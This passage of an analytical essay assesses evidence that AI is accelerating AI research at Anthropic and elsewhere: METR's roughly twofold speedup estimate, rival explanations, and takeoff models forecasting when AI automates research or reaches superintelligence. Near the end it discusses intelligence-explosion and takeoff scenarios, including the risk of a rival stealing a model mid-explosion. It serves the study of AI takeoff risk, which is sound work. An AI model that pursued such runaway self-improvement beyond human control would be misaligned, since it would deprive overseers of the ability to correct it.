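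METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method affects the estimate about as much as the noise in the scores does.

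Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on less clearly defined work, including much research, may have sped up less.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide and 1.4 may be too low.

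METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but this estimate is much less certain. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI systems had also not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

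Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can examine the benchmark trend but has to take the causal judgement largely on trust.

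METR had no financial stake in the answer, and the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### Anthropic's estimate of just under two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

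In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

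The uncertainty is too large for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

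The question in dispute has also changed quickly. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that AI might substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

### Was it a bend or a jump?

A single large jump in scores can look like a faster rate of improvement. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph, on which scores have risen about 29 points a year since October 2025. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the rate had stayed at 15 but scores had jumped once by 10 points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 30 points, and the pace would appear to have doubled.

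Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was an unusually large step. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the trend would predict, since leaked information placed it in a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. The post also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's.

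METR's data are hard to explain by a single jump alone. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but notes that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend. Including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. In that case, the acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central estimate.

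dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and suspects that they are different versions of the same trained model. If so, these points are not independent evidence, and the true uncertainty is larger than the confidence interval suggests.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The remaining alternative to AI's help is compute for experiments, which could have sped up the search for better algorithms. Experiment compute would have to have grown faster than before, because growth at the usual rate would not have changed the trend.

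### Reinforcement learning as the rival explanation

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may simply have gone through a change that OpenAI went through a year earlier. In a November 2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that the best ECI score in the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no sign of it until late 2025, when their scores began rising twice as fast.

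Each company's pace therefore doubled once and was roughly steady before and after. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning. If that was enough to double OpenAI's pace, it could have doubled Anthropic's later without any feedback loop. OpenAI's earlier doubling would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, because the earlier period then includes that acceleration.

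Reinforcement learning can produce a long burst of progress that eventually ends. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute, the developer can scale it up 50-fold without buying more chips by raising its share to half. After that, the share can at most double. The essay *METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year in early 2026, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. The essay forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to use a sizeable part of the compute.

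METR agrees with nostalgebraist that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But according to Cotra, METR thinks AI's help is probably most of the reason progress is still fast. METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public evidence about as well as METR's, although the ECI data for single companies are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist admits.

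Growth in a combined total can also speed up when no single company does, because the faster-growing companies become a larger part of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This could reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows 10-fold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Similarly, the industry's best ECI score can start rising faster just because a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

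### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted data not used in the fit. One was a straight line and another was a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity at a finite date. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. But reasoning models seemed to be the cause. A hyperbola can also beat a single straight line when the data contain only one bend, so these results are better evidence that progress sped up than that it is still speeding up.

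Newer ECI scores are above the trend. Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above both that trend and the previous record of 169. The five-point gain over the record equals about four months of progress at the old rate. A few days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. Two models above the trend are weak evidence that progress has sped up, but the OpenAI result matters because nostalgebraist's explanation predicts no second acceleration at OpenAI.

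If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should see a large effect too, since its models are nearly as good. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looked for this effect in data on research acceleration that OpenAI released in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, and each contributor was producing about eight times as much code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising, which Grendel1209 took as evidence against METR's conclusion.

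The flat number of experiments suggests that something other than coding, probably compute, limits how many OpenAI can run. It is weaker evidence of how much each experiment achieves, because AI could help researchers choose better experiments or prepare them more carefully. The comparison would be more useful if OpenAI let outsiders study its internal models, as Anthropic did.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in slope around January 2026 in many public records of discoveries and found mixed results. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The data-transfer program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and the encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. METR also found some acceleration in mathematics but said it was hard to measure. AI helped solve three problems in 2026 from well-known lists of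 open questions, which METR considered only weak evidence.

Neither kind of discovery directly makes AI better. Faster and more efficient algorithms are much closer to what drives AI progress, and the note found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of them. The solver Gurobi improved by a factor of only about 1.4 over its four releases from 2022 to 2025. The chess program Stockfish improved at its usual rate, and contributors credited a language model in only one code change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the five contributions credited to AI supplied a fairly small share of the total gain.

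The public record shows little sign of a general acceleration in algorithms, which is puzzling because AI systems have done well on single optimisation problems that researchers gave them. One possible reason is money, since companies have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is secrecy, since a laboratory has good reason to hide a better training method. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier models, so the public may be working with weaker tools than the company's own staff. The public record is therefore some evidence against a general acceleration, but it cannot rule one out inside the laboratories.

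### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument starts from a labour speedup of about 10x, which a doubled pace of progress seems to require. Better models should speed up researchers further, and faster research should produce even better models sooner, so each step should take less time than the last.

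How far this goes depends on how quickly the pace rises. Over the past year, Anthropic progressed at roughly twice its old pace. The table starts from that doubled pace and shows how much progress would follow over the next twelve months under four simple assumptions.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace at once | 1 |
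| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 |
| Doubles with every two old-pace years of progress | 3.4 |
| Doubles with every old-pace year of progress | Infinite after about 9 months |

The third row extends last year's trend. Progress also goes to infinity, but only after about 17 months, and the first year brings less than twice as much progress as a constant pace would. The trend cannot show whether 3.4 years of progress at the old pace would be enough for superintelligence. Reaching superintelligence within a year would therefore require either that it is already close or that the pace doubles more easily than it did last year.

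The premise fails if the acceleration came from a one-time cause. Neither a new, larger tier of models nor a move to large-scale reinforcement learning can keep raising the slope. If METR is right about the 80%, these causes explain little of the current pace, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

The speedup might not compound even if AI caused all of it, because AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the pace. If the pace doubled and then stayed constant, that would be a large effect of RSI, as when F is 0.5 in the first table, but it would not lead to the explosion that Cotra's extrapolation describes. A shortage of compute for experiments could also keep the speedup from compounding.

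Delays would also slow compounding. dprkay expects a fairly long wait between a model becoming available and later models improving because of it. If the wait is six months, the researchers' gains from the autumn 2026 models would not show up in new models before spring 2027.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the strongest support for Cotra's premise, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A company could also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that in September, while METR was still at work, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

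### What another year could settle

If ideas get harder to find as fast as the first table assumes, a one-off speedup with no feedback should have mostly faded by October 2027. A slope still close to twice the old one would be evidence against such a speedup, though continued growth in reinforcement learning's share of compute could keep the slope high for longer. A slope three or more times the old one would be much harder to explain without feedback.

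Benchmarks may not be good enough to show the difference by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If models reach the top of the available tests, measured progress will slow even if real progress does not.

A company could get an answer sooner by experiment. It could randomly assign some research teams to use a year-old model for a few months, then compare how many compute multipliers they find with how many other teams find using the newest model. The difference would show how much AI is speeding up research now. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether each gain in capability speeds up research by more or less than the last. A chart of benchmark scores can show this only after years of data.

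## Takeoff forecasts with and without the feedback loop

Forecasters have published several mathematical models of takeoff since 2023. Removing AI's help with research from such a model only means changing an equation, which is easier than taking AI away from a real research team. But the headline forecasts all include that help, and none comes with a matching forecast that leaves it out. The published equations and the forecasters' own revisions still give some idea of how much difference it makes.

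In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model that divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He estimated the effective compute needed for an AI that can do all of them, based on comparisons with the human brain, and made a lower estimate for an AI that can do 20% of them. As effective compute grows from the lower figure to the higher one, AI takes over more tasks. This increases research effort, which speeds up software improvement and makes effective compute grow faster.

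With Davidson's settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The feedback loop was unchanged, so this shift of roughly ten years came from the new data about the inputs. Most of the shift probably reflects the ordinary accumulation of improvements, since AI contributed little to research in most of those years.

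### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts later, when AI can already do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume a company can replace each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on in their model, the number of chips stays fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software quality.

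The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities. The first is how many times faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their evidence includes a survey of five researchers, who guessed that overall progress would speed up by 2x to 20x. The second is the return to research, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimate this at 6 to 16 years' worth of recent AI progress and describe the estimate as partly guesswork.

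They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, AI made more than three years of progress within a year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that better software and more compute have together produced in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress without more compute takes six years' worth of software improvement.

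The initial speedup alone would give a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year. If the pace of software progress jumped once and then stayed constant, it would have to jump at least 6-fold to produce that much progress. Their range for the jump is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of a jump that large is log(32/6)/log(16).

| Progress, in years at recent rates | Published chance | Chance if the initial speedup never changed |
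|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years within one year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | about 10% | 0% |

Over a whole year, further acceleration barely changes the odds, because the simulations in which progress speeds up and those in which it slows down roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters much more for the fastest scenarios. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and without it, ten years' progress in four months would be impossible within the ranges the simulations use.

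But a constant pace already needs a good deal of feedback. Ideas get harder to find, so AI labour has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. The next table shows what Davidson and Houlden's equations give when AI labour stays fixed instead. It uses an initial speedup of 8, a return of 1.2 and a limit ten years of progress away. (It also assumes that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.3, which turns 900 times as much labour into roughly an eightfold speedup.)

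| Who does the research | Progress in the first year | Time to make three years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| People, with staff and chips growing as in recent years | 1 year | 3 years |
| People, with staff and chips fixed | 0.4 years | about 130 years |
| AI, with its labour fixed at the starting level and chips fixed | 1.4 years | about 16 years |
| AI, with its labour growing as software improves and chips fixed | 4.3 years | 7.5 months |

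When AI labour stays fixed, progress starts at four times the recent rate but falls below that rate within about six months. Even a 900-fold increase in labour therefore has only a brief effect if labour then stops growing. The first and last rows give the fairest comparison, because outside inputs would probably keep growing if AI didn't help. Between those rows, the feedback loop makes three years of progress about five times as fast as ordinary accumulation does.

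The result depends heavily on the return to research. With a return of 0.7, the first year would bring 1.0 years of progress with fixed AI labour and 1.8 years with growing AI labour. The equations leave out the time needed to train each new model, which would slow progress most in the last row. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. But they conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, and possibly more than 10 times, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

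### When early help counts for less

The AI Futures Model starts before AI can do all the research. Its inputs include forecasts of a leading company's compute and staff, and it uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the company needs to automate all its coding. In the model, AI helps research by writing code, which lets the company run experiments sooner, and by gradually acquiring research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers.

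The project had published an earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. With typical settings, the forecast date for AI that could outperform a company's whole coding staff was January 2027 in that model and December 2031 in the December 2025 model. The gap of almost five years becomes closer to three years if the earlier model extrapolates time horizons exponentially.

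About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help research before that point. The earlier model assumed that a lasting doubling of research productivity would permanently double the growth rate, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It also overestimated how much modest AI would speed up research, partly because of a programming error. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and the need for experiment compute added about another. Changes to other settings account for the rest.

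The revision weakens the feedback loop without switching it off. Reducing AI's early help delayed full coding automation by about two years out of seven. Removing that help altogether would presumably delay it further, though the revision doesn't show by how much.

The older model of what happens after coding automation came closer to a forecast without feedback. For each step between two milestones, its builders first estimated how long the existing human staff would need to do all the software research themselves. They then shortened that time according to how much they expected AI to speed up the work. This makes the contribution of the feedback loop easy to see, but the human-only times were guesses about research nobody has done.

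In the newer model, research taste determines whether takeoff accelerates without more chips. With typical settings and without extra compute or better coding, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months. In the earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten would take just over three months. The newer model's simulations vary widely, and in 38% of them the doublings get shorter.

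The assumed shape of time horizon growth, which is separate from AI doing research, matters at least as much as early feedback. The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, assuming exponential growth instead delays full coding automation from 2029 to 2034. Faster-than-exponential growth could therefore bring takeoff much closer even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

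METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and finds that its conclusions mostly hold. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI does more than 99% of AI research by 2035 and software becomes between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient. That range is too wide to be strong evidence about feedback, since it easily includes the roughly 20,000-fold rise that would result if efficiency simply tripled every year from 2026 to 2035. The date of 99% automation depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows.

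The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extend that trend. For example, if uplift were 2x and uplift minus 1 doubled every six months, uplift would reach 10x after about 19 months. Their dates moved only slightly earlier in this update.

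The largest change followed METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had forecast the earliest dates in the group, previously gave a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

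Changes in the estimate of how much AI currently helps thus pushed the forecasts back by years in 2025 and brought them forward by years in 2026. The most recent forecasts are only as reliable as METR's estimate of how much AI contributed at Anthropic.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A software loop is only one way for AI to speed up its own development. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, better AI also improves research in other sectors, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI trends reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

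The main result combines the two kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed that infinite growth would also require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself. They are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The loops with the best odds also take the longest to complete each cycle. If software feedback is weak, takeoff could still accelerate, but over years rather than months.

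Eli Lifland, who also helped build the AI Futures Model, adjusted his forecasts for this reason. With his settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out automated chip production and growth in the wider economy, which have little time to matter within one year but more within three.

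Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further and expect AI to create most of its value by automating ordinary work across the economy, with research a smaller part. This is partly because a researcher's job requires many different skills, so an AI that could do all of it could probably do many other jobs too. Davidson's reply, according to a summary posted under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, is that AI can be expected to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the broader economy. They therefore disagree partly about the length of that gap. If it is several years, the research loop could transform AI before the economy has changed much. If it is a few months, the two kinds of automation would arrive almost together, and the slower loops would have more influence.

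### How quickly a weak loop becomes a strong one

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Companies will use the mediocre AI as soon as it is worth using, so progress will already be faster when the great AI arrives. Progress would therefore not jump suddenly from human speed to machine speed.

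Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor suggests that a small increase in feedback can have a sudden effect at the critical point. In a 2013 essay, he argued that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds", citing evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how steeply feedback strength rises as AI approaches human ability. Suppose one AI makes research 1.5 times as fast and a later one makes it 10 times as fast. Christiano's argument implies that there will be AI systems in between, while Yudkowsky expects the time between the two to be very short. Recent events support Christiano's view that smaller speedups come before larger ones, because AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's research noticeably while people still did much of it. These events are weaker evidence about how long the interval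 will last.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and caused an economic explosion soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling to happen first. Weak self-improvers could still come before strong ones, but that wouldn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

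### How far software can go without more chips

Researchers also disagree about how many times software can improve tenfold on the same chips before the feedback loop runs out. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that the loop would produce more than one tenfold gain. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one such gain equals about a year of progress. Any further progress would depend on more chips and data, which people and the wider economy would have to supply. With Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 tenfold gains, the loop could produce most of the progress.

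Part of their estimate comes from comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, and calculate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The remaining gains, which are much more speculative, would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do, for example with better data.

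Erdil and Kokotajlo debated this question in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, described an explosion that might bring ten years of progress in about six months with chips and data held fixed. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence too weak to justify a higher number. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over all AI research in 2027.

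Kokotajlo expects many of AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. The fixed supply of data would then no longer be an obstacle. But he assumes that a better learning method exists and that AI can find it with the available chips. Erdil's doubts are largely about these assumptions.

Erdil's odds are less sceptical than they sound. Davidson and Houlden give a 10% chance of ten years' progress in four months and a 20% chance of the same progress in a year, assuming AI has already taken over all the research. Erdil's 10–20% covers a similar event but also accounts for the possibility that AI won't have taken over the research by 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore much further from Davidson and Houlden's model than Erdil's is. Patel also reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than expected, and that both think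 even the lower odds justify serious planning.

### How much extra research labour is worth

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If strength means the same as F, this puts F between 0.1 and 0.2. Long-run growth with feedback would then be only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without it, and ordinary accumulation would supply 80–90% of that growth. That range for F is below both rough calibrations based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which gave 0.59, or 0.29 after allowing for experiment compute. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

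*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process. Each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That last point looks weaker now, because Naam wrote in September, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

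Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, though they accept that progress has accelerated. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The rising cost is good evidence that the return to research isn't so high that difficulty hardly matters. It doesn't show that F is below 1, because progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

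Patel answers the sceptics by comparing AI research with mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel argues that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The comparison works best for research with quick tests, and less well for changes that help mainly at large scale.

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that plentiful AI labour would greatly speed up research. They ask how much slower an AI company would be if it had 30 times fewer researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly. Most people would expect a drastic slowdown. If cutting labour by a factor of 900 slows research that much, increasing it by the same factor might speed research up a lot.

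The second step doesn't follow if labour and compute complement each other. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, changing labour 900-fold in either direction changes the speed of research 30-fold. With an elasticity of ½, a 900-fold cut makes research about 450 times slower, but a 900-fold increase makes it only twice as fast. Someone can therefore agree that losing researchers would be disastrous and still think that adding millions of AI researchers would help little without more chips.

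So Naam and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much useful research each further gain in AI labour produces. The answer matters a lot for takeoff because AI labour could grow so much. By Greenblatt's estimate, a million-fold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more capable. Davidson and Houlden apply this to six years of progress and get 30 million superhuman researchers, up from 30,000 at the level of top experts. Those researchers would find the next gains very quickly if labour is valuable even with a fixed supply of chips, but if chips limit them, most would be waiting for experiments to finish.

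Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the debate matters much in practice. Smith expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon, with or without an intelligence explosion, because capabilities are already improving so fast. This is the strongest case for accumulation because it doesn't depend on any assumption about feedback. The difference in timing could still matter a great deal to people who have only months to respond.

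### Gains that spread and gains that one developer keeps

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much of a developer's progress comes from improvements it discovers on its own. The larger that share is, the further one developer could pull ahead of the rest.

Developers who share their improvements can accumulate them much faster, even without feedback. Suppose four developers each find five improvements of 1.2x each in a year. If they keep them secret, each developer gains about 2.5-fold. If they share them and all twenty are different, each gains about 38-fold. But if all four find the same five, sharing adds nothing. The slowdown from secrecy therefore depends on how often developers make the same discoveries.

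Sharing also strengthens the feedback loop. Take two equal developers, and suppose that each 1% gain at either one eventually causes a further 0.4% gain there and, if they share, a 0.3% gain at the other. If g₁ and g₂ are their long-run growth rates and e is the growth that outside inputs alone would support at each, then

g₁ = e + 0.4g₁ + 0.3g₂

g₂ = e + 0.4g₂ + 0.3g₁

Solving these for different cases gives the first developer's growth:

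| Use of AI in research | First developer's long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Both use it and share the gains | 3.3e |
| Both use it and keep the gains secret | 1.7e |
| Only the second uses it, and it shares the gains | 1.5e |
| Neither uses it | e |

In this example, secrecy halves the speed of progress. The table also shows that an experiment at one company could understate the effect of RSI. The first developer's long-run growth would fall by 55% if it alone stopped using AI in its research, but by 70% if both developers stopped. The drop is smaller when it stops alone because it still benefits from improvements that AI helped its rival find, which the company would see as ordinary outside progress.

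Sharing matters less to a developer whose own feedback strength is above 1, because it could keep accelerating alone and secrecy would protect its lead. If that strength is below 1, secrecy mainly slows the whole field. Kokotajlo expects events much like those in *AI 2027*, but he doesn't expect any company to have as large a lead as the scenario's fictional leader.

Developers may also fail to keep their gains private. Christiano told Patel that security at leading laboratories is too weak to protect very powerful models or the techniques for building them. A rival that stole a model halfway through an explosion would immediately gain its research ability without having to discover the improvements behind it. The original developer might then find it much harder to slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress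 until they can protect their models and research secrets.
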